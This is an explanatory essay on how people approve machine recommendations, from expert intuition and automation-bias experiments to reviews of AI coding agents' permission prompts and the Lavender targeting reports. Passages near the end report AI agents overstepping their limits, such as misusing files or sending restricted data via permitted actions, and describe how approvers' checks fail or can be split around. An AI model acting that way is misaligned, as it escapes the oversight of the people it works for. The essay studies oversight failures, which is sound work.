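Kahneman and Klein explain that people's confidence often depends on how well the information fits together, not on how good it is. Weak evidence, when repeated, can therefore make people very confident. On the *Vincennes*, several people reported an F-14 to Rogers, but the identification came from one misattributed signal.

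According to Larrick and Feiler, people who are 90% confident in a prediction are typically right only about 70% of the time. An approver who requires 90% confidence before saying yes could therefore be wrong three times as often as expected.

Experts are better at noticing that a situation doesn't fit a familiar pattern, as the fire officer did when he ordered his crew out of the burning house. An approver's sense that something is odd about a request may therefore deserve more weight than a feeling that everything is fine.

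### Where Kahneman and Klein still differed

Kahneman and Klein had different hunches about how often expert intuition fails, partly because researchers in their fields use different standards. Those in Klein's field compare experts with the best people in the same job, while those in Kahneman's often compare them with the best possible use of the available information. An experienced clinician can do better than any novice and still do worse than a simple formula.

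Kahneman and Klein also felt differently about using formulas in place of judgement. A review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, found that formulas did better than people in 63, about as well in 65 and worse in eight. Both men think formulas do well partly because they apply weak cues consistently, while a person may judge the same case differently on another day. When organisations have trouble introducing formulas, Kahneman tends to see obstacles to overcome, and Klein sees reasons to doubt that the formulas are worth it.

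The review is good evidence for using formulas in repetitive decisions with measurable outcomes, but much weaker evidence about decisions at fires, where someone first has to notice the relevant facts. Both men accept that a formula needs a body of similar cases and fairly stable conditions. They also agree that people should supervise it, but warn that supervisors tend to become passive.

### Occupations that teach the right and wrong lessons

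In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that researchers had reached opposite conclusions about experts partly because they had studied different jobs. In his review, he found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters, grain inspectors and insurance analysts, but poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts.

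In the jobs where experts did well, people tended to face similar problems repeatedly, get feedback, and judge things rather than human behaviour. Shanteau also thought it helped if what they judged stayed still. That can't be essential, since his successful experts included test pilots.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some parts of their jobs and not others. Auditors, for example, can be expert at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. An approver may similarly be excellent at finding honest mistakes but poor at recognising deception.

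The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished "kind" settings, which provide accurate feedback, from "wicked" ones, where feedback is missing or misleading. Didau (2015), in *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?*, quotes Hogarth's example of a kind setting, weather forecasting, where forecasters soon find out whether they were right. Even so, they are less successful at predicting hail than temperature and ordinary rain.

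One of Hogarth's examples of a wicked setting is an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to predict which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands in between, so he was giving them the disease. Every new case made him more confident, so more experience would only have made the problem worse.

### Fire commanders, doctors and approvers of rare hostile events

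Fire commanders meet both conditions fairly well. Heat, smoke and sound have physical causes, and a commander can often see within minutes whether the water is working. But the commander learns only about the action taken. If a risky attack from inside the house succeeds, nobody finds out whether a safer one from outside would have worked too. Experience also helps less with an unfamiliar fire, as the chiefs at the oil pumping station found.

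An emergency doctor also has fairly dependable cues but may rarely learn what happened to patients after they left. Suppose a doctor misdiagnoses 100 of 1,000 patients. If 90 of those 100 recover anyway or go to another hospital, the doctor hears about only ten mistakes and may believe that 99% of the diagnoses were right. The hospital could fix much of this by sending doctors the final diagnoses.

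Rare hostile requests are much harder to learn to recognise. An approver who checks 200 requests a day sees 44,000 in a working year of 220 days. If one in 10,000 is an attempt to steal data or cause damage, the approver sees only four or five hostile requests a year.

Suppose that 90% of hostile requests have an odd feature that appears in only 1% of harmless ones. This is a very good cue, but an approver who investigated every request with the feature would examine about 444 a year and find only four attacks. Because over 99% of the investigations would find nothing, the approver might reasonably, but wrongly, learn to ignore the feature.

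The feedback is misleading in other ways. If the approver refuses a request, nobody may ever learn whether the action would have done harm. If the approver lets an attack through, the damage may appear months later or not at all. But colleagues complain immediately when the approver holds up a good request, so the feedback favours fast approval.

Unlike a fire commander, an approver may also face an attacker who finds out which cues approvers check and makes the next request look more routine.

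After ten years, this approver will have seen 440,000 requests, including about 44 attacks, and may not know that most of those were attacks. Larrick and Feiler point out that people stop improving when practice no longer challenges them. Long experience would probably make the approver fast and accurate on ordinary requests and more confident about every request, but not much better at spotting attacks.

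An employer could provide better practice by adding invented attacks to the queue and promptly telling approvers which ones they missed. One a day would give them 50 times as many attacks as they would otherwise see. This would help only if the invented attacks resembled real ones, so someone would have to keep them up to date.

### Training people to pause and plan

UK fire commanders get less practice than they used to because there are fewer serious incidents. In *Goal-Oriented Training Affects Decision-Making Processes in Virtual and Simulated Fire and Rescue* (2015), Cohen-Hatton and Honey tested whether an hour of training could change how commanders decide. Half the commanders got standard training, while the rest learned to ask three questions before acting: why am I doing this, what do I expect to happen, and are the benefits worth the risks?

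The researchers then filmed them handling simulated incidents, including a house fire with a child reported trapped inside. As in the earlier helmet-camera study, commanders with standard training usually went straight from assessing the situation to giving orders. Those who had learned the questions were much more likely to state a plan first. They also talked more about how the incident might develop:

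| Setting | Commanders | Comments anticipating events, standard training | Comments anticipating events, three questions | Response to surprises, standard training | Response to surprises, three questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality, three incidents | 46 | 5.0 | 11.8 | 5.7 seconds | 4.5 seconds |
| Training ground, three incidents | 10 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 2.6 seconds | 1.8 seconds |
| Burning building, one incident | 24 | 0.9 | 4.9 | 1.5 seconds | 2.7 seconds |

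The difference in anticipation was statistically significant in virtual reality and at the burning building. None of the differences in response time was significant, and Cohen-Hatton and Honey conclude that the questions didn't generally slow commanders down. That conclusion seems too strong for the burning building, where the results are compatible with anything from responses 0.3 seconds faster to responses 2.6 seconds slower.

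They acknowledge that they didn't measure whether the decisions improved. The training also asked commanders to answer the questions aloud, so some may have just voiced the same plans they would have made before. That could still be valuable, because hearing a plan lets the crew question it.

Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020) measured pilots' decisions in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*. They taught 12 airline pilots to respond to a surprise by taking a deep breath, reading out the basic instruments, working out what was wrong and then making a plan. Another 12 pilots did not learn this routine. All 24 then flew four simulated flights in which something went wrong.

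Pilots with the routine met 60% of the researchers' criteria for good decisions, compared with 34% for pilots without it. For example, they were more likely to give themselves extra height or a longer approach. But they met only 55% of the criteria for immediate control of the aircraft, compared with 78% for pilots without the routine. The two groups were equally good at identifying the problem.

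In one flight, loose cargo slid backwards and forced the nose up. Recordings survived for eight of the pilots with the routine who let the nose rise too far. Five of them started reading out instruments before bringing it back down, although the researchers had told them to control the aircraft first.

A routine like this is useful when it is safe to wait, as it usually is if the system does nothing until an approver says yes. If the system acts unless someone objects, the approver should stop the action first and then think, provided that stopping it isn't also dangerous.

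The US Navy's research on decisions under stress led to training on when to pause. *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* (Cohen, Freeman and Thompson, 1998) describes a method for training naval officers and experiments that tested it. Officers learn to consider whether they have time to think further, whether a mistake would be serious and whether the situation is unusual. If so, they look for gaps and contradictions in their understanding of what is happening.

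Cohen, Freeman and colleagues tested a version of this kind of training with the US Army. *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment* reports that it didn't reduce officers' confidence in their assessments or make them overreact to new information. This suggests that officers can learn to question their assessments without doubting everything or becoming indecisive. It doesn't show that their assessments were more accurate, since confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

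Kahneman and Klein both liked another exercise, the premortem, which Klein developed. A team imagines that its plan has ended in disaster, and everyone takes two minutes to write down why. People tend to think of more criticisms when they treat failure as certain. An approver with one minute could do a shorter version by imagining that the action has ended in disaster and asking why.

### Practising with unpredictable cases

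Standard drills had left the 747 pilots poorly prepared for unfamiliar emergencies. Vidulich and Tsang also criticise such training and cite an analysis of Asiana Airlines flight 214, which crashed at San Francisco in 2013. Its pilots had 26,000 flying hours between them but didn't recognise that their approach was outside safe limits.

In 2018, the researchers who ran the surprise-stall experiment tested a different kind of training. Twenty airline pilots spent about half an hour in a simulator practising engine and rudder failures in a small propeller plane. Ten knew which failure was coming and repeated the same one several times. The other ten practised the failures in a mixed order with varying details, and often knew only that something would go wrong.

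All 20 then flew a harder test in which one engine lost power and the rudder later stopped working properly. Nine of the ten pilots with unpredictable practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the other ten. Four of the others lost control in the air.

The difference is very large, even for such a small study. During practice, though, the more successful group had taken longer to identify the failures, so an instructor who judged the methods by how smoothly practice went could easily have picked the worse one.

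The benefit didn't clearly extend to a different kind of problem. Neither group had practised with false airspeed readings, and when tested on them, pilots whose practice had been unpredictable took an average of 118 seconds to identify the fault, while the others took 136. That difference could easily be chance. The training probably taught them how uneven engine power affects a plane rather than how to handle surprises in general. The pilots took the tests right after practising, so the study can't show how long the benefit lasts.

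### Making the decision in advance

People can also do the difficult thinking before they are under time pressure. Airline crews do this with V1, the take-off decision speed. If an engine fails below V1, the pilot stops. Above V1 there may not be enough runway left to stop, so the pilot takes off on the remaining engine power. The crew work out V1 before each flight from the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather, so during take-off they only have to compare their speed with it.

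A simplified calculation shows why this helps. If an aircraft accelerates at a rate a, brakes at a rate b and has a runway of length D, the highest speed from which it can stop in time is

v = √(2Dab / (a + b)).

On a 2,050-metre runway, an aircraft that accelerates at 2 metres per second squared and brakes at 3 can reach about 70 metres per second, or 136 knots, and still stop before the end. Surprise delayed pilots in the stall experiment by about two seconds. A pilot who started braking two seconds after reaching this speed would run off the end of the runway at more than 70 knots. Real calculations include an allowance for reaction time, but nobody could do them during take-off.

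Commanders can plan ahead in a similar way. The Aegis commander who held fire when two Iranian fighters circled his ship chose in advance how close they could come before he would shoot. An approver's organisation could forbid anyone to approve deleting customer records unless a recent backup exists. The approver then checks one fact instead of weighing the whole request.

### When advance rules fail

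A rule can give the wrong answer if conditions differ from those its designers assumed. If water on the runway halved the braking in the example above, the highest safe stopping speed would fall from 136 knots to 115. A pilot who followed the rule correctly and braked from 136 knots would run off the end of the runway.

A rule set in advance may also depend on a judgement that still has to be made. V1 works well for an obvious engine failure, but less well for a burst tyre, which the pilot first has to identify. If the aircraft is too badly damaged to fly, continuing the take-off could be disastrous even above V1. Rogers had planned to fire when the approaching aircraft came within 20 nautical miles, but he still had to judge whether it was an attacker.

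Attackers can exploit rules they know about. If deleting more than 1,000 records needs a second approval, an attacker can make several requests to delete 900 records each. A daily limit on total deletions would make this harder, but the organisation has to anticipate the tactic and set the limit beforehand.

Letting people depart from the rules in exceptional cases doesn't fully solve these problems. UK fire commanders can depart from standard procedures when circumstances justify it. But *Decision Making Within and Outside Standard Operating Procedures* reports that firefighters did this more often in a simulated incident where the guidance didn't allow it than in one where it did. The two incidents also caused different levels of stress, and the researchers suggest stress may affect whether people use discretion. If so, commanders may stick to the standard procedure in the emergencies where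 they most need to depart from it.

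## Experiments in which people approve a machine's recommendation

An organisation can write rules only for the cases it foresees. For the rest, it may have a computer recommend an answer and ask a person to accept or reject it. Researchers have tested this arrangement with pathologists, with volunteers who compared faces or searched X-rays of luggage, and with people supervising AI agents that carry out tasks such as sending emails and editing files. Some experiments varied how much time people had, and others how much they could see.

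### How researchers measure automation bias

Automation bias can lead people to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, or to follow a wrong recommendation. Most of the experiments below measure the second kind of mistake.

The simplest measure, often called over-reliance, is the share of wrong recommendations that people accept. It can exaggerate the machine's influence, because some people would have made the same mistake alone. A stricter measure counts only cases in which someone had the right answer and abandoned it because of wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that put this at 6% to 11% across several medical specialties.

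When the answer is a number, researchers can also measure how far people move towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a pathologist first estimates 20%, the machine suggests 40% and the pathologist settles on 30%, the advice has a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely. A high weight isn't necessarily a bias, because averaging the two estimates is sensible when the adviser is about as accurate as the person and makes different mistakes.

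### Pathologists working against a countdown

Rosbach and colleagues ran one of the few experiments on this question with trained professionals. They tested 25 pathologists, two residents and one other member of pathology staff, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. Participants estimated what percentage of the cells in an image of tissue were tumour cells. Pathologists do this routinely, usually at a glance, because some genetic tests are unreliable if the sample contains too few tumour cells.

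The experts judged 20 images alone. Two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images. The estimates came from a real AI, which was very accurate on about half of the images and often far off on the others.

The researchers counted an estimate as right if it was on the same side of a cutoff as the true value. The cutoff was 25% tumour cells, which one kind of DNA test requires.

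| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, working alone | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error, with the AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Right answers overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Average weight given to the AI | 0.48 | 0.54 |

Wrong advice led participants to abandon a right answer in about 7% of the aided judgements. The countdown had no detectable effect on this rate, but there were so few cases that the experiment could easily have missed a true rise or fall of about four percentage points.

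The experts relied on the AI more when the countdown was running, and the difference was statistically significant. When wrong advice changed their minds, their errors also seemed larger under the countdown. This second result is weaker because it compares 19 cases with 19 others and the errors varied a lot. By a rough calculation, the errors could plausibly be anywhere from 4 points smaller to 21 points larger under time pressure. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in the cases where wrong advice changed the experts' minds, the weight of the AI's advice was 0.58 without the countdown and 0.65 with it.

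The figure of 7% is a share of all aided judgements, including those where the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. If the AI was on the wrong side of the cutoff for a fifth of the images, for example, the 38 cases would be about a third of the judgements in which it could have misled someone. But the AI may not have caused all 38 changes, because nobody judged the images a second time without it. Someone who estimates 24% one day might well estimate 27% two weeks later with no advice.

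The AI also led experts from a wrong answer to a right one 29 times. By this count it did slightly more harm than good, even though it reduced the average error. For example, if the true figure is 24% and an expert moves from 10% to 26%, the error shrinks from 14 points to 2, but the answer is now on the wrong side of the cutoff. An approver's yes or no also depends on a cutoff, so advice that improves their understanding of a case can still lead them to the wrong decision.

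More experienced experts gave the AI less weight, by about 0.06 for each step on a four-step scale from under five years of experience to over 15. This would protect them from bad advice but also make them slower to accept good advice. Experts who felt more confident while using the AI gave it more weight, so an approver's confidence in a joint decision may partly reflect the machine's influence.

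A mistake can be harder to notice when a colleague or machine agrees with it. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) report that experts followed the AI more closely when its estimate resembled their own mistaken one. The researchers had expected time pressure to strengthen this tendency, but it seemed to weaken it, even though the experts relied on the AI more overall when hurried.

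### Why earlier experiments disagreed

Earlier research had produced conflicting results on whether time pressure makes people depend more on machines. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), Rice, Keller and colleagues had people look for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. Hurried people followed the aid more, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened their results when it wasn't.

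According to earlier findings described in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013), people with plenty of time tended to ignore even a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Hurried people complied with the aid and did at least as well as it would have. In the follow-up experiment, this benefit of time pressure was smaller when the targets were easy to find. In a simulation of missile-strike planning, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues found that people used the automation more often when time was short, though they didn't clearly change their strategy.

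Rosbach and colleagues cite 2022 work by Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey as evidence that time pressure can reduce reliance on a machine's advice. Rieger and Manzey gave participants 4.5 or 9 seconds to search an X-ray of luggage. When the machine gave its advice before the search, hurrying reduced accuracy both for the people who received it and for those working without it. When the advice came after people had inspected the image, hurrying worsened performance only for those working without it. Time pressure never improved the overall results, although it had in the drone task.

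Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, recorded how 45 novices searched X-rays of bags for a gun or knife by uncovering small parts of the image with a mouse. Those given ten seconds got 90.4% right, and those given five got 83.7%. Hurried people looked at less of a harmless bag before calling it safe, and they missed more weapons. An automated aid also led people to search harmless bags less thoroughly, but they did not rely on it more when hurried.

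Rieger and colleagues suggest several reasons why their results differed from the drone experiments:

- The earlier experiments imposed much tighter time limits, which may have left people little choice but to follow the aid.
- Their own aid was right only 85% of the time.
- The luggage task was fairly easy, and people did slightly better without the aid (88.3%) than with it (86.3%).

These differences partly explain the conflicting results. A person whose accuracy drops from 90% to 75% when hurried does better by following an aid that is right 95% of the time, but worse by following one that is right 60% of the time. The drone and luggage experiments tested different points along this range. But people need a way to know how reliable the aid is, and an approver who rarely hears about wrongful approvals may not have one.

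### When people change their answers more

A newer experiment shows how hard it is to separate greater trust in a machine from greater need for it. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 untrained people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. After each pair disappeared, participants said whether the two faces belonged to the same person. They then saw a simulated facial recognition system's answer and could change their own. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

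Participants changed 17.7% of their answers after a two-second look and 14.8% after a ten-second look. But their first answers were worse after the shorter look, so they disagreed with the system more often and had more reason to change them. They might have trusted the system equally in both cases.

When the system was wrong, seeing its answer made people less accurate at every viewing time. Their accuracy fell by 44% of its starting level after a two-second look and by 31% after a ten-second look. The difference between those drops wasn't statistically significant, but the system made only two mistakes at each viewing time, so the experiment had little chance of showing whether hurried people are easier to mislead.

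People who were only guessing were misled most often, switching to the system's answer in 33% of the cases where it was wrong, compared with 7% for people who had felt certain. They also couldn't look at the faces again before deciding. An approver is in a similar position if the evidence is no longer on the screen when the recommendation appears.

With the system's help, participants got 79% of the answers right, compared with 92.3% for the system alone. They would have done better on average by accepting every recommendation, but then they would have caught none of the system's mistakes, and catching mistakes is usually the reason for having an approver.

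### Showing advice before or after the person's own answer

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which volunteers played doctors treating sick aliens. They had to apply a list of rules to each alien's symptoms and choose a medicine. The best medicine earned one point, an acceptable but inferior one earned half a point, and a wrong one earned nothing. An AI made recommendations, each with a short explanation. It recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time.

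Some participants saw the AI's recommendation along with the puzzle. Others had to answer first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, and about half saw timers on the screen. One timer counted down the session, and the other gave a recommended time of 60 seconds per puzzle, though people could take longer.

| | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Flawed advice accepted |
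|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no timers | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| No AI, timers | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Advice first, no timers | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| Advice first, timers | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Own answer first, no timers | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| Own answer first, timers | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

With timers, people who saw the advice before answering were 14 seconds faster than those who answered first and scored about the same, but they accepted significantly more of the flawed advice. Without timers, the order made little difference.

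Hurried people earned about 30% more points per minute when they saw the advice first. However, half of the flawed recommendations were inferior medicines that still earned half a point, and people who accepted more advice also accepted more of the good advice. For an approver, a wrong approval may do much more harm than a right one does good. If one wrongful approval could wipe out a company's records, it would be worth spending 14 seconds to catch more of them.

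Swaroop and colleagues also found that hurrying can become a habit. In their first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. People who had worked with timers stayed fast after they were removed. If a manager removes a deadline, staff may therefore not return to careful checking immediately.

Some people accepted flawed advice much more often than others, and this difference persisted from the first half of the session to the second. Under time pressure, the people who accepted it more often scored 70% on hard puzzles when they had to answer before seeing the advice, and 55% when they saw the advice first. Those who accepted it less often did about as well either way and were faster when they saw the advice first. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that an employer could save time by requiring an independent answer only from some approvers,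 or only on difficult cases.

The stage at which people are hurried may also matter. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and colleagues, who found that giving people less time to study a case before answering had no consistent effect on how much they relied on the AI. But when people had less time to reconsider their answer after seeing the AI's advice, they usually relied on it less.

A possible explanation for several of these results is that hurried people tend to keep whichever answer they have first. They have little time to be persuaded out of their own answer, or to find fault with the machine's if they see that first. The pathologists were closer to seeing the machine's answer first, since they saw the AI's estimate with the image and had given their own answer two weeks earlier. This can't be the whole explanation, because the luggage searchers also saw the advice first and didn't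 depend on it more when hurried. But an approver normally sees the proposal first, so hurry seems more likely to cause wrongful approvals than wrongful refusals.

### What the approver can see

People can reject a bad proposal for a good reason only if they can see what is wrong with it. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers decided whether to approve actions proposed by an AI agent. Some looked harmless in isolation but broke a restriction the user had set at the start. For example, the agent might send a file to an approved recipient, but the file would contain data the user had said not to share.

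Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful proposals, for a total of 960. The researchers gave each group of 20 people a different screen. The first showed a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a complete log of what the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but it linked the relevant earlier steps to the proposed action and showed their combined effect, though not whether the action broke the rules.

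| Screen | Wrongful approvals | Wrongful refusals | Median time | Questions about the case answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds | 57.1% |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds | 67.9% |
| Full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds | 76.7% |
| Same facts, reorganised | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds | 81.7% |

Most of the large drop from 55.0% to 24.2% came from adding facts. The benefit of reorganising them is much less certain. After adjusting for differences between the tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimate that reorganising reduced wrongful approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. It also didn't help when the problem depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such proposals with each screen.

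Better screens helped people tell bad proposals from good ones, rather than just making them more suspicious. Out of 120 proposals of each kind, the reorganised screen led to 37 fewer wrongful approvals than the short description and seven more wrongful refusals. When bad proposals are rare, there are many more good ones to refuse wrongly. In the earlier example of 10 bad proposals in 1,000, at the same error rates, people using the short description would approve five or six bad proposals and refuse about 83 good ones. With the reorganised screen, they would approve two or three bad ones and refuse about 140 good ones. The reorganised screen would do less harm overall only if a wrongful approval were at least 19 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. The approver would also need nearly five more hours to review the 1,000 proposals with it.

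Error rates in practice would probably differ, because people who see mostly sound proposals tend to approve. The volunteers were also unpaid, came from social media and weren't trained approvers. A professional might know which details to look for, but might also have stopped reading them closely.

When a screen explains an action's consequences, the approver may trust the explanation without checking it. The explanations in the user study were correct. Hossain and colleagues separately tested whether software could find the problems itself. The software correctly flagged 107 of 120 rule-breaking actions, missed seven, and reported that it had too little information about the other six. If an approver relied on a reassuring summary of one of the seven missed actions, the added explanation could itself cause automation bias.

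The same software could also block actions without asking anyone. With one AI agent, this cut the test runs in which a harmful action went ahead from 52 of 120 to six. Legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 to 100. Automatic blocking could leave approvers more time for the uncertain cases.

### Too little time or too little evidence

The volunteers took longer when they had more to read, but this doesn't show that the extra time made them more accurate. They had no deadline, and those with the reorganised screen were both faster and somewhat more accurate than those with the full log. In the evidence accumulation model, a better screen raises the drift. If the screen contains nothing that distinguishes a good proposal from a bad one, the drift is zero and extra time doesn't improve accuracy.

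To separate the two causes, researchers have to vary both the time and the information. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* describes an experiment that did so. Participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. They were less accurate with 12 seconds, and more accurate when the display was more transparent about the automation. But the more transparent display didn't reduce the loss of accuracy caused by time pressure.

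The other experiments give rough estimates of how much too little evidence and time pressure each contribute to these errors. Hossain's volunteers approved 55% of the harmful proposals when they saw the short description. They approved less than half as many with a better screen, so too little evidence probably caused most of those wrongful approvals. In the alien experiment, hurried people who saw the advice first accepted 59% of the flawed recommendations, and unhurried people accepted 41%. Time pressure therefore accounted for less than a third of the flawed advice that hurried people accepted. Among the pathologists, time pressure didn't change how often they abandoned a right answer because of wrong advice.

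People who approve a machine's bad recommendation under moderate time pressure would probably have approved it with more time too. This conclusion comes from comparing quite different tasks, and the time limits were fairly mild. People had 60 seconds for puzzles that took unhurried people about 76 seconds, and pathologists often make their estimates at a glance anyway.

Tighter limits could make time the main problem, especially when the screen has a lot to read. Half of the volunteers' decisions with the full log took more than 38 seconds. If an employer introduced that log but still expected an answer in 16 seconds, most approvers would have to decide before they finished reading.

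## Approval at work: software and military targeting

Each of Hossain's volunteers made 12 decisions about an AI agent's actions. People who approve proposals for a living may make dozens or hundreds in a day, often with no time limit. The volume of requests can still hurry them, and a long run of similar requests can dull their attention even when they have plenty of time. More time would help a rushed approver, but one who has stopped reading the requests probably needs fewer of them.

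### Reviewing code written by AI

Programmers usually submit a change to shared software for a colleague to review before it becomes part of the program. AI coding agents now submit changes too. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written changes on the code-sharing site GitHub. Together they wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025.

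The reviewers approved 30.1% of changes in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8% in the later half. Most of the later reviews still didn't end in approval. About half of the reviewers became more approving, and 28% became less so. Between the tenth of reviews where reviewers had the least experience with agents and the tenth where they had the most, comments on the code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and formal requests for changes fell from 11.2% of reviews to 5.6%.

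The median time between an agent submitting a change and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. This doesn't show that reviewers took more care, because the measure includes any time they spent asleep, in meetings or on other work. If a reviewer receives a change at nine in the morning, opens it at five in the afternoon and reads it for two minutes, the recorded time is eight hours. Yu and colleagues think the reviewers may have built up a backlog, so that each change waited longer and got less attention. Volume would then explain the greater leniency, though Yu and colleagues didn't test whether the busiest reviewers became the most lenient.

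Yu and colleagues' preferred explanation for the rise in approval rates is that reviewers got used to approving agents' work and checked it less closely. The main rival explanation is that the code got better, since all four main agents received updates during 2025. The researchers take it as a sign of declining effort that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. This is weak evidence, because reviewers would also approve better code more often and comment on it less.

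Approval of changes written by humans in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. They may have grown careless about agents' changes, or the agents may have improved. Approval of agents' changes rose with the number of them a person had reviewed, but hardly at all with the date. Software updates should have affected everyone at about the same time, so this counts against the idea that the code improved. However, experienced reviewers may have learned which tasks to give an agent and how to describe them, which would have improved the code they saw.

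Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality. Counting the faults later found in changes approved early and late would do much to settle the question.

### Why a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness

Coding agents also ask for permission before actions such as deleting a file or running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

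A user's approval rate doesn't show how carefully they review commands. Suppose 3% of the commands are bad. A careful user who refuses only those approves 97%. A careless user who refuses 3% at random also approves 97%, but catches only about 3% of the bad commands.

The rate becomes informative only when someone knows roughly how many proposals are bad. If r is the share that people refuse and b is the share that are bad, then

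largest possible share of bad proposals caught = r / b (or 100%, if r is larger than b).

If users refuse 3% of commands, they could be catching every bad one if 1% are bad, but at most 30% of the bad ones if 10% are. Anthropic says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so a 97% approval rate is compatible with excellent checking.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents, and takes this as a sign that they look harder at plans. That may well be true, but people can also reject a safe plan because they want the work done another way, so the two rates measure different things.

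The published rate also leaves out prompts that users have chosen not to see. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files and judged that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt had given too little information, as when it showed a routine-looking command that ran a harmful script. People mostly report things that go wrong, so these counts don't give a failure rate.

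### What happened when a prompt was dangerous

An Anthropic test with a known right answer provides much better evidence of careless approval. The company hired 1,053 testers who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, Anthropic replaced an ordinary prompt with the text of a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The company's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

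Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This suggests volume matters, although people who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts. But testers already missed about 83% early on, so fatigue built up during the session can explain only a small part of the problem.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make the automatic check the default. It had been more cautious in an earlier post, where it called the switch "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action by hand. In the test reported in that post, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped.

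### How programmers explain their approvals

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share may be higher because people tend to overstate their own diligence.

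Some interviewees blamed volume. One said there was "no way" to go through all the requests. Another had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike and "after that, I stopped caring". Others described deadlines. A programmer with three hours to deliver some work said, "I'm not going to read anything." The survey doesn't separate these causes well. For example, 42.1% said they sometimes skipped an agent's explanation of its reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information, but a single answer covered all three reasons.

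Checking requests less closely can make sense when mistakes are easy to undo, because it saves attention for requests where they aren't. Most respondents (76.6%) said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 82.2% were more willing to approve requests when the agent worked in an isolated environment. This approach works only if people can recognise dangerous requests, and Anthropic's testers mostly didn't refuse one that was meant to be obvious.

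### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024, +972 Magazine, a news site run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, reported that the Israeli army was using an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspected militants. According to an excerpt in Longreads (2024), early in the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone. One source said officers normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

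Common Dreams quotes a source called B., who spent 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. "I had zero added value as a human," B. said, "apart from being a stamp of approval." B. said officers at first checked whether the machine was confused, but later relied on it.

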